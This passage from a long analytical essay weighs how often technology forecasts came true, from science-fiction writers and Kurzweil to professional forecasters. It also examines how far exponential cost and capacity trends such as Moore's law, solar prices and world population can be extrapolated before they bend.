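Some of the doubtful grades went against the writers. In 1960 Clarke wrote that surgeons would one day operate on patients a world away, and Arb marked him wrong because such surgery is still rare. But in 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg by remote control. Clarke also predicted that every hospital would be able to call on the best specialists this way, which hasn't happened, but he set no deadline.

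Luu accepted that even under a stricter reading, the three writers would score well above the futurists he graded himself. His objections therefore weaken Karnofsky's "fine" but don't show that the record was a disaster. They weaken the comparison with present-day forecasts more. A forecaster who gives a date, a quantity and a probability is attempting a harder task than Clarke was, so Clarke's half marks don't imply that such a forecaster would score as well.

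### Heinlein's space travel and electronic "brain"

Heinlein's score depends heavily on how a few of his forecasts are interpreted. In "Where To?", the article with the four dotted curves, he wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years and was "breathing down our necks". Arb dated the forecast to 1949, eight years before Sputnik, and marked it wrong.

A reader objected that people had traveled in space well before 1999. Arb's data collector replied that Heinlein had meant mass space travel. In the surrounding passage, a couple discuss an elderly aunt who has moved to the Moon because of her weak heart and wants them to visit. The forecast failed completely if it meant mass space travel, but taken literally it was one of the best Heinlein made.

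The data collector and the reader also disagreed about Heinlein's claim that interplanetary travel was waiting at the front door, cash on delivery, and "yours when you pay for it." The data collector took this to mean tickets for ordinary customers, while the reader took it to mean that the technology would be ready whenever somebody chose to fund it. In 1965 Heinlein wrote that "we" were now paying and that the cost was high, which can only refer to government programmes. His comment supports the reader's interpretation, but it also makes the forecast harder to defend, because the public has paid for sixty years since then and nobody has yet travelled to another planet.

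The third dispute went the other way. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar net, run by a multiple electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb marked this right, apparently because aeroplanes have autopilots and the US Air Force had an airborne command post. The same reader took Heinlein to mean that a central computer would control the planes, and would have marked the forecast wrong. The data collector agreed that the grade was a mistake and changed it to ambiguous, but the reader still thought it should be wrong. Heinlein seems to have agreed with the reader. In 1980 he wrote that the fully automated system "ought to be built", and that computers should handle all routine take-offs and landings, which he put at more than 99.9 percent of the total.

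Heinlein has only 60 clear verdicts, so reversing one changes his overall score by 1.7 percentage points. Reversing twelve in the same direction would raise his score to 52 percent or lower it to 12 percent.

Critics had reached opposite conclusions about Heinlein long before Arb began. In 1997 Justin Rye went through his forecasts for 2000 one by one and found them laughably inaccurate. Wright replied in the same format with his own judgments, and called the forecasts, on the whole, "both bold and accurate". He gave an A for a bull's-eye and a B for a forecast that was accurate but not a bull's-eye, so a near miss that Luu would fail could earn a B from Wright.

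Some of Heinlein's safer hits show why a forecast's difficulty matters. He predicted that there would be no time travel, but hardly anyone expected that there would be. He also predicted that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold. Karnofsky admired this forecast until he found another text in which Heinlein said that medicine would conquer the cold, along with cancer and tooth decay, so Heinlein was certain to be right about the cold in one of the two texts. On the forecasts that Arb rated difficult, Heinlein had one hit and sixteen misses.

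### Luu's gradings of the futurists

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, another way of choosing people without looking at their results. Several had made few forecasts he could grade, including Alvin Toffler, whose *Future Shock* (1970) included a series of rising travel speeds much like Stine's but whose forecasts were mostly too vague. Three had made enough definite forecasts for a score. Patrick Dixon scored 10 percent, Kurzweil 7 percent and the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent. Kaku's score covers only the first part of one book, which Luu did not finish.

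For contrast, Luu added some people who had predicted well. He gave the programmer Steve Yegge four and a half points out of nine for his 2004 forecasts about computing. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets. Luu also admired internal memos by Bill Gates and other Microsoft executives in the 1990s, though they contained too few dates to score. He concluded that forecasters succeed through detailed knowledge of a field rather than by applying one big idea, often exponential growth, to everything.

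Luu's comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion. He picked the successful predictors from memory, as he said, so his comparison group has the fault that Cowen warned against. Yegge mostly looked five to ten years ahead, while many of the futurists looked further. Caplan mainly bets against other people's extreme claims, much as Jack Smith denied the psychics' claims, and this is a poor way to foresee a large change. However, Luu's low scores for the futurists don't depend on the comparison, and he found specific faults in their reasoning. For example, Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would get cheaper, but he inferred that homes would have many of them by 2005.

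### Why Kurzweil scored both 86 percent and 7 percent

Kurzweil has claimed that 127 of 147 forecasts, or 86 percent, were correct. Twelve of the 127 were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two late. Without them the figure is 78 percent. Other people who graded his forecasts all arrived at much lower figures.

| Graders | Forecasts | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172, for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
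| Volunteers from the website Youtopia | The same 172 | 30% true or weakly true |
| 34 volunteers | 105, for 2019 | 24% true or weakly true |
| Luu | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% |

*Assessing Kurzweil* (Stuart Armstrong, 2013) reported the first two volunteer gradings of forecasts from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Armstrong organized one, and Malo Bourgon set up the other on Youtopia. Volunteers rated each forecast as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Armstrong's nine volunteers rated 46 percent false or weakly false, slightly more than they rated true. The Youtopia group rated 57 percent false or weakly false. Although both groups used the same forecasts and scale, they differed by 12 percentage points on the share they judged right.

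Part of the gap between 86 and 7 percent comes from comparing different lists. Luu graded a Wikipedia list that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited in support of the 86 percent, rather than Kurzweil's 147 forecasts. Much of that list concerned 2019, and every set of graders scored Kurzweil lower for 2019 than for the earlier date. The volunteers' results for the two dates suggest that the later date alone could lower the score by nearly half.

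The graders also divided the text differently. Armstrong got 172 forecasts out of the chapter, and his readers argued about how to split them. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks because local roads had mostly stayed the same. Luu instead marked a whole forecast wrong if any part of it was wrong. Kurzweil had said that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized kind was in use.

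Words such as "common" and "typical" caused similar trouble. One of Armstrong's readers observed that Kurzweil seemed to call a product common once a shop sold it, even if it was expensive and few people owned one. A forecaster who reads his own text that way will count hits that other readers would not. He also knows what he meant, which sometimes gives him a fair reason to disagree with another reader, but misunderstanding alone cannot explain a gap of 44 points.

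Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the volunteers rated 12 percent of the forecasts true, 12 percent weakly true, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false, and could not decide on 10 percent. The raters agreed unanimously on only five forecasts, all of which they rated false. Most of the five concerned virtual reality, such as a fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

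Luu thought these percentages were meaningless because they pool all the volunteers' ratings, and volunteers could skip any forecast. He preferred to average the ratings for each forecast and round to the nearest grade. By that method, only 3 of the 105 forecasts are rated true.

His objection is weaker than it sounds. Twenty-four of the 34 volunteers rated all 105 forecasts and supplied more than four-fifths of the ratings. *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019*, the instructions for the exercise, said each volunteer would get the list in random order, so those who stopped early had still rated a fair sample. Only four people left gaps, and removing their ratings did not change the percentages.

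Averaging the ratings also distorts the results by pushing disputed forecasts toward the middle. If half the volunteers call a forecast true and the other half call it weakly true, its average is already on the borderline. By the same rule, only 32 of the forecasts, or 30 percent instead of 52 percent, come out false. Luu quoted the small number of true forecasts to show how badly Kurzweil had done, but averaging also removes many of the false ones.

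The forecast that volunteers rated most accurate was that a human underclass would continue to exist. Kurzweil's correct forecasts on Luu's list were similarly safe, including continued economic growth and wide use of cochlear implants, which doctors were already fitting in steadily growing numbers in 1999. None of these depended on accelerating returns, so a fair test of Kurzweil's law should exclude them and use the forecasts that only someone who believed the law would have made. He did much worse on those, at least by the dates he gave, though some may only be late. One of Armstrong's readers noted in 2020 that several of the software forecasts, such as live captions and machine translation in conversation, had come true within the previous few years.

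### Professional forecasters

Researchers have also graded more sober forecasts than those of Kurzweil, who is unusually bold, and the three novelists, who wrote mostly to entertain. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who worked at an American policy institute, published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright and a panel of judges found about 45 percent of these forecasts accurate, close to the scores of Asimov and Clarke.

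Accuracy varied widely between fields. About 80 percent of forecasts about computers and communications were right, while fewer than half came true in the other fields. This is better evidence for trend reasoning than anything in the Arb count, because computing is where capacity kept growing exponentially. It also fits Stine's results, where his speed curve failed but his forecast about circuits succeeded. But forecasts about computing are not always reliable. Most of Kurzweil's were about computing too, and he missed far more of them because he predicted particular products, such as displays built into glasses and contact lenses.

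The researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed Albright's results for Open Philanthropy, concluded that Kahn and Wiener had been grossly overconfident. He took "very likely" to mean a probability of 90 to 95 percent, but only 45 percent of the innovations arrived. Karnofsky replied that people can be overconfident and still make interesting forecasts that often come true. A forecaster with a 45 percent hit rate can indeed be worth listening to, but anyone deciding how much to rely on a single forecast needs to know that "very likely" meant slightly less than an even chance.

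In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti examined forecasts of military technology made in the 1990s for twenty to thirty years ahead. The assessors rated the forecasts' overall accuracy quite high. Kott and Perconti also found that accuracy differed greatly between technologies for gathering and processing information and technologies for producing physical effects, so a single figure for all military technology would be misleading. Karnofsky mentions two other studies, in which the forecasts' overall accuracy was 76 and 37 percent, and says that neither number means much unless the reader knows how hard the forecasts were.

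### Scoring with language models

All of these counts took a great deal of labour, which is one reason there are so few. In *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, posted in January 2025, Jonny Spicer (2025) reported that he had begun automating parts of Arb's method, with promising preliminary results. Footnotes and drafts circulated with the idea suggest using language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to extract and score the forecasts. Spicer hoped to automate most of the steps so that many more people could be graded, and he asked readers whose records they wanted to see evaluated.

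Automated scoring would help most with the problem of selection. Arb read a third of three writers' nonfiction, but a program could process all of it, along with the work of fifty forgotten writers. It could also grade every forecast under both Luu's rules and Karnofsky's to show how much the scores depend on the rules.

Grading forecasts with a language model would still require judgment, such as whether Heinlein meant mass space travel. The model may repeat the opinions of critics whose essays were in its training data. That data also covers how the twentieth century turned out, so the model's ratings of difficulty could be biased by hindsight, as people's ratings are. Anyone using a model would need to check a sample of its grades against those of careful human readers.

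### What would settle the question

The forecasters' record in the counts so far is hit-or-miss, in that they were often right but somewhat more often wrong. That does not mean they were guessing blindly. A random claim about technology fifty years ahead would very rarely come true, and Asimov's and Clarke's forecasts came true much more often than that, even under strict scoring. Heinlein's bolder forecasts and Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 did worse than "hit-or-miss" suggests.

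A better test would start with forecasts that have dates. Of the 458 forecasts in Karnofsky's tables, only 25 were difficult, were purely about technology and had a definite date. The writers got 11 right and 7 wrong, and the other 7 were ambiguous. Twenty-five forecasts are too few to show much about three writers, let alone science fiction as a whole.

The graders should also not know whose forecasts they are reading, because an admirer of Asimov may read a vague sentence generously and a critic of Kurzweil may read one harshly. Someone else could remove the names, divide the text into separate claims and define a hit for each before anyone looked up the outcomes. This would stop graders from favouring a particular writer, though they would still know recent history.

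The hardest part of judging a hit rate is finding a baseline, because the rate is impressive only if other people would have done worse. For a baseline, Arb's graders guessed how surprising each forecast had been, and such guesses are easy to dispute. For example, Arb lowered its difficulty rating for Clarke's 1964 prediction that people would be able to reach friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were, and Karnofsky thought the change was a mistake.

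Asimov got 10 of his 28 difficult forecasts right. How impressive that is depends on how likely an informed person of his time would have been to get each one right. If the chance was 20 percent, the expected number of hits was between five and six, and the chance of getting ten or more by luck was about 4 percent. If it was 35 percent, the expected number was about ten.

One of Armstrong's readers suggested measuring this directly by showing a new set of forecasts to ordinary people, asking which ones they believe, and comparing their scores with the forecaster's when the date arrives. Another reader may already have had some of the data, because he had read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in high school when it came out and marked in the margins whether he agreed with each prediction. He thought the book might still be at his parents' house.

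## How far exponential trends can be extended

Counting how many old forecasts came true tests both the trend and the forecaster. Researchers can test the trend alone by fitting a curve to the early part of a data series and comparing its extension with the later data. This is difficult because an exponential and an S-curve fit early data about equally well but diverge widely later.

### Telling the curves apart

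The S-curve can be written as x = Ku/(1 + u), where K is the ceiling, u = e^(k(t − t₀)), and t₀ is the date at which x reaches half of K. Long before t₀, u is very small and x almost equals Ku, which is the matching exponential. Dividing the S-curve by this exponential gives 1/(1 + u), so the S-curve falls short of the exponential by a fraction u/(1 + u), which equals x/K. An S-curve that has reached a fraction f of its ceiling is therefore below the matching exponential by exactly the fraction f of the exponential's value, and its growth rate has fallen by the same fraction, from k to k(1 − f).

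| Share of ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Growth rate, as a share of the original | Growth still to come | Original doubling times until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99% | 100-fold | 6.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 95% | 20-fold | 4.2 |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 10-fold | 3.2 |
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 4-fold | 1.6 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 2-fold | 0 |

A quantity that follows a logistic curve and initially doubles every two years takes about six years to grow from 10 percent of its ceiling to 50 percent, where its percentage growth rate is half what it was at the start. At 10 percent of the ceiling, the only sign of this slowdown in the data is that the quantity is 10 percent below the exponential trend.

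Even that gap assumes perfect data and a forecaster who already knows the matching exponential. The price of solar modules, for example, fell by about 10 percent a year in the data from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), with random variation of about 15 percent from one year to the next. If watts per dollar followed an S-curve and had reached a tenth of the ceiling, the average annual improvement would be 9 percent instead of 10. Detecting that difference at the usual standard of two standard errors would require about 900 years of data at the slower rate.

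Epidemiologists have the same trouble when they estimate the final size of an epidemic from its early cases. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) proves that perfect data on new cases would determine the parameters of a generalized logistic curve. In practice, the uncertainty therefore comes from noise and short series rather than from the equation. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (2026) notes that parameters can remain uncertain to different degrees even when the fitted curve closely matches the observations.

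Theodore Modis, who insists that all growth follows S-curves, fitted two of them to world population in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He got a ceiling of 9 billion people from twentieth-century data, but 1.75 trillion from data going back to the time of Christ, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent either way. The larger ceiling is almost 200 times the smaller, and even the bottom of its range is far above 9 billion. He suggests that new S-curves might follow the present one, which could reconcile the two figures, but a forecaster can't tell from the fitted curves alone which ceiling comes next.

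### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

World population is also the subject of the best-known hyperbolic forecast. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

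N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t the year. The typical error of the fit was about 7 percent, and *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* calls the fit extremely accurate. As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and N grows without bound. The three researchers gave that date an uncertainty of five and a half years.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Annual growth by the formula | Actual annual growth, about |
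|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14.4% | 1% |

The formula's estimate was about 12 percent too low in 1975, about 12 percent too high in 2000, and more than three times the actual population by 2020. For decades, it seemed accurate or, if anything, too low. In 1987 the American management scholar Stuart Umpleby published a follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms reports in a talk abstract, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the supposed doomsday.

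The formula's failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate, which peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula required it to keep rising. The actual rate fell below the formula's in the mid-1970s, but population was still above the curve and took another twenty years to drop below it. During those years, the forecast would have looked successful to anyone who compared only the totals.

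The researchers chose a hyperbola because people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming the hazards that limit it. Animals in a crowded habitat compete for food, and their growth slows as their numbers rise. If each person's contribution to growth rises in proportion to the population N, total growth rises with N², which gives a hyperbola. Population growth fitted this account until the 1960s because better medicine and farming cut death rates while birth rates in most of the world stayed high.

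The link between technology and births then ended. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and fewer than two and a half by 2020. *End of the world in 2026?*, which compares the formula with later data, attributes the mismatch to the model's lack of any limit on resources. But food supply per person rose while growth slowed, so hunger is a poor explanation. Modis thinks richer people found things they would rather do than have children, which fits the timing better, though he doesn't test it. The 1960 article noted that halving the birth rate would stop the growth. The birth rate roughly halved over the next sixty years, and the population is still rising only because of the large number of young people already born.

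An extrapolation's length is better measured by the number of doublings it adds than by the time it covers. Von Foerster and his colleagues considered theirs short because it went only 4 percent beyond their last data point, as a share of the time since Christ. They also calculated that Napoleon could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within thirty years. But their curve is a hyperbola, which doubles infinitely many times in the last seventy years before the predicted doomsday.

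### Tests on the costs of many technologies

A single curve is weak evidence for or against extending exponential trends. In 2013 Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and two colleagues compared several forecasting formulas on the costs of 62 technologies. These included a generalized Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. According to the summary in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law was not far behind. The square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the forecasting horizon, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate.

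The two laws nearly tie because, if cost falls as production to the power −b and production grows as e^(gt), then cost falls as e^(−bgt), which is Moore's law. Their forecasts can differ only when production stops growing exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up test, found that the two laws' errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size.

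Farmer and François Lafond then asked how far such a forecast is likely to be wrong. They used a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ the average yearly change, and n a random shock with standard deviation K. In an ordinary trend line, a good year is a temporary departure and cost soon returns to the line. In a random walk the shock is permanent, and the next year's change starts from the new level. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on the last m yearly changes, the squared error is roughly proportional to

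τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from future shocks, so more past data cannot reduce it. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the trend from a limited sample, and it is the larger of the two once the horizon is longer than the record. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of one year's random variation.

| Years ahead | Six years of past data | 34 years of past data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
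| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

To test this, Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of 53 technologies from each past date, using only the previous six years of cost data. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as a simple random walk would give. Farmer and Lafond matched the observed errors by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next, with one adjustable parameter for all the technologies.

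The direction of the forecast errors matters as much to the trend argument as their size. Beyond about eleven years, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than Farmer and Lafond forecast. They had fewer data at those horizons, but we would expect a slight shortfall if exponential trends gradually slowed.

### A worked forecast

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. With μ = −0.10, the central forecast for 2030, seventeen years later, is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15. The standard deviation of the logarithm of cost is about 1.03, given K = 0.15, 33 yearly changes and the carry-over of shocks. The 95 percent range runs from about $0.02 to $1.18. The chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 was about 5 percent.

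So a forecast based on 34 years of data, for one of the steadiest price declines in energy, spanned a sixtyfold range seventeen years ahead. Prices so far have been close to the centre of the forecast range. For 2023 the same method gives about 33 cents in 2020 dollars, and *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) puts the actual figure at 26 cents.

Forecasts of faster trends have smaller errors when the error is measured in years. Farmer and Lafond's figures for the transistor are μ = −0.50 and K = 0.24, from 38 years of data. Over the following twenty years, their formula gives a central forecast of a 22,000-fold fall in cost, with a 95 percent range from roughly 600-fold to 800,000-fold. At the transistor's pace, either end of that wide range is only about seven years from the centre. For solar modules in 2030, the same calculation gives about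 twenty years. The smaller error helps arguments about computing, as long as future shocks resemble past ones. The model doesn't include a physical ceiling, which would be a different kind of event.

Farmer co-authored most of these tests, so results from other researchers are useful. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a test that fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts for 2014 to 2018 fell within its prediction intervals, though four years is a short horizon. The review also describes a 2021 study that compared expert forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws. All the methods, including the two laws, tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

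Baumgärtner and Farmer update the comparison with about 20,000 data points on solar and wind costs. They write that earlier projections from integrated assessment models, the large energy and climate models behind many official scenarios, greatly overestimated the future cost of renewables, while simple trend forecasts did quite well. They then compared their own forecasts with about 570 newer scenarios for 2040. For solar power, 85 percent of the scenarios had higher costs than their central forecast. Much of the difference disappeared when they corrected outdated starting costs in the scenarios, so people can underestimate an exponential trend just by using old data.

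### Whether the datasets favour survivors

Records of technological trends can be selective, just as memories of predictions can. People tend to record the price of a technology that improves for decades, while one that stalls may leave no long price series to test. Farmer and Lafond say availability was their main criterion for including data.

Farmer and Lafond also excluded the 13 of their original 66 technologies whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 included nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive, as well as crude oil, petrol, maize and cane sugar. Farmer and Lafond explained that they wanted to study technologies that improve. But they judged improvement from each whole series, including the years that their test forecasts were supposed to predict. A forecaster working before those years could not have known which technologies to leave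 out.

The effect on their error formula may be modest. Their method extends the recent trend, so it would have forecast a flat price for a product whose price had been flat. Technologies that improved for six years and then reversed pose a greater risk, because each would have added a large error, with actual progress slower than forecast. They therefore probably underestimated the shortfall at long horizons.

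The sample is also weighted toward chemicals and metals, which make up 39 of the 53 technologies. Only four are computer or electronic hardware. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so those series end just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the cost of making many of the products. All the series measure unit cost, which leaves out capacities such as the top speed of crewed vehicles, which stopped rising in 1969. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they removed various series, but that test can't show how including the missing technologies would have changed the results.

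The tests show how well forecasts work for technologies that went on improving, but not how often a technology that is improving now will keep improving. Measuring that would require a sample that includes the failures. For example, someone could take every product in an industrial handbook from 1970 and find its price for each later year.

### Moore's law and the effort behind it

Moore's law has lasted longer than almost any other fast trend, though its rate has not been constant. Modis points out that in 1965 Gordon Moore estimated that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every year, and that he later changed this to every two years. Over twenty years, that revision reduces the projected increase from a factor of about a million to a factor of about a thousand.

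The two-year pace also took more and more work to maintain. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. It found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate stayed roughly constant, productivity per researcher must have fallen by the same factor. By this accounting, a workforce of the original size would now need about 36 years for each doubling.

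The first trend therefore depended on a second, the growth in the number of researchers. An 18-fold rise is a little over four doublings, or about one per decade. Growth at that rate can continue for a long time but not forever, since ten more doublings would require about a thousand times as many researchers. Companies might also stop hiring long before they ran out of people, if the next generation of chips no longer repaid its cost. Vinge had made a similar point when he wrote that hardware performance would level off unless engineers could automate its design.

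Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in an earlier version of the study, in which the number of researchers rose 25-fold. Chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first, for only 25 times the effort. It argues that researchers have therefore become vastly more productive, and that it is odd to assume exponential growth should be the normal case.

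Both descriptions are correct, since one uses percentages and the other uses numbers of transistors. Percentages matter more for the trend argument because the argument's timetable depends on further doublings. Moore's law supports the claim that exponential growth can last half a century, but it is weaker evidence that such growth happens by itself.

Forecasts of the end of Moore's law have a poor record as well. In 2012 Modis expected the number of transistors per chip to grow at most eightfold more, reaching a ceiling in the late 2020s. Poulson, the Intel processor he used as evidence of a slowdown, has 3.1 billion transistors, so his ceiling would be about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023, has 92 billion, more than three times that. From Poulson to the M3 Max, the count doubled about every two and a quarter years, slightly slower than Moore's law.

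### Modis's objection to Kurzweil's data

Modis is on firmer ground about the data in Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Its opening chapter plots milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang through the first life to the Internet, and the time between them shrinks along what appears to be a smooth trend. Kurzweil presented this as the agreement of 15 independent sources. Modis replied that all the data came from two of his own articles, and that he had already warned readers about their weaknesses:

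- One set of milestones had come to him without dates, and he added the dates himself.
- Another consisted of his own guesses. He says that both of these sets were heavily biased by the other twelve.
- Some data had weak origins. One set came from a biology professor's class assignment on the Internet, which later disappeared.
- Kurzweil's fifteenth source was an average of 13 of the other sets.

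Averaging existing data adds no information, and people who consult one another's lists tend to agree. Neither problem affects Kurzweil's plot of computation per dollar.

Modis also criticized the R² values that Kurzweil printed beside his exponential curves. R² measures how much of the variation in the data a fitted line accounts for, with 1 being a perfect fit. It is nearly useless for deciding between an exponential and an S-curve. An exponential fitted to a noiseless S-curve, from a thousandth of its ceiling to half of it, has an R² of about 0.997 on a logarithmic scale, even though the percentage growth rate has halved by the end of that range.

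Modis prefers to compare the squared errors of an S-curve and an exponential. For the American economy, he found that the S-curve fitted about three times better, and concluded that growth would slow progressively from 2013. Growth has not slowed so far. Real output grew by about 2.4 percent a year from 2012 to 2024, compared with about 1.8 percent in the twelve years before. The S-curve fitted past data better but did not predict the next decade correctly, and Modis had criticized Kurzweil for the same fault.

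The milestones allow a rough test of the trend. Two decades after his original article, Modis wrote in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The intervals between these dates roughly halve, so all later milestones would have occurred by the early 2020s. Such a series is exponential when plotted against milestone number but hyperbolic when plotted against time, and *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* treats it as a hyperbola.

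Modis is probably right that developments since 1995 don't amount to three milestones on the scale of the origin of life. But he chooses what counts as a milestone, and an opponent could include the smartphone. His own S-curve puts the next milestone around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, and readers could also disagree about whether that one has happened.

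Computation per dollar is a better test of Kurzweil's claims because it can be measured in a defined unit. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a commentator's newsletter, says that a thousand dollars should have bought about 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2023, and that Kurzweil's own data fell short by a factor of about a hundred. If that is accurate, computing kept improving but did not follow the accelerating curve. A newsletter is a weak source for this comparison, and the result depends on which machines and prices are used.

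### Signs that a trend is about to bend

Modis proposes estimating how close a technology is to its limit from how quickly its products replace one another. In his model, each new product is a small S-curve within a larger one, and the small curves become shorter as the larger one nears its ceiling. He applied this to Microsoft Windows, where XP had lasted longest before its successor arrived and the next two versions lasted a little over half as long. From this he estimated that the technology was about 70 to 80 percent exhausted. But Windows 10 then went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP. Release dates depend on marketing as well as technology, so they are a poor guide to a physical or economic limit.

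The growth rate is a more reliable sign if the noise is small. If the rate of improvement fell by half, an observer would need about four years to detect the change in transistor costs but about 36 years for solar modules, given the year-to-year variation in Farmer and Lafond's data. Both figures would roughly double if shocks carry over from one year to the next. A slowdown in computing should therefore be visible fairly soon after it starts, while a slowdown in a slower, noisier trend could go unnoticed for a generation.

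Breaking a cost into parts can give warning before the total changes much. Baumgärtner and Farmer did this for onshore wind. The cost of turbines has fallen by about 4 percent a year since 1980. The other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen at all in almost three decades of data. Suppose that each now comes to $700 per kilowatt:

| | Turbine | Other costs | Total | Annual fall in the total |
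|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $700 | $700 | $1,400 | 2% |
| In 25 years | $258 | $700 | $958 | 1.1% |
| In 50 years | $95 | $700 | $795 | 0.5% |

Even if the cost of turbines keeps falling exponentially, the total cost of wind power will level off as the costs that aren't falling come to make up most of it. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the total to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. They suggest that larger turbines save money on equipment but are harder to install. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, and the cost of installing them has fallen along with the cost of the panels. The floor for wind is itself an extrapolation because it assumes that the other costs will stay flat, and an easier way to install turbines would lower it.

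The clearest evidence of how far an exponential trend can be extended is a limit measured independently of the trend. Solar and wind capacity have grown roughly exponentially for forty years, with no significant slowdown. But Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at present rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. If capacity doubled every three years, the two sources would supply only a quarter of that energy six years before reaching the limit.

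Moore's law and Wright's law would also give different forecasts if solar construction slowed. If costs continue to fall with time, as Moore's law assumes, Baumgärtner and Farmer's central forecast for 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour. If costs fall with cumulative production, as Wright's law assumes, they would fall more slowly, and the forecast rises to between $12 and $15.

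## Whether growth in capacity brings transformative change

A technology's capacity can keep growing as predicted without changing daily life much. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calculated that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2012, but wrote that progress in computing has "no necessary implication for aggregate economic growth". Computing can't substitute for food, and most goods still require labour, energy and materials.

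The premise that enough capacity brings transformative change combines three claims, and any one of them can fail while the others hold:

1. **From capacity to ability.** More computation lets machines do useful things that they could not do before.
2. **From ability to adoption.** People and firms put the machines to work and get more finished products from them.
3. **From adoption to economy-wide change.** The gains are large enough, in enough industries, to alter how most people live.

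### Moravec's estimate of the brain

The best-known attempt to connect computing speed with ability is *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University (Moravec, 1998). Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

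Moravec expected supercomputers to pass that speed within a decade and home computers to reach it before 2030. The calculation assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, which nobody had measured. His earlier estimates, which he listed in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), were lower:

| Date of estimate | Operations per second | What Moravec expected |
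|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips in about ten years, given an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

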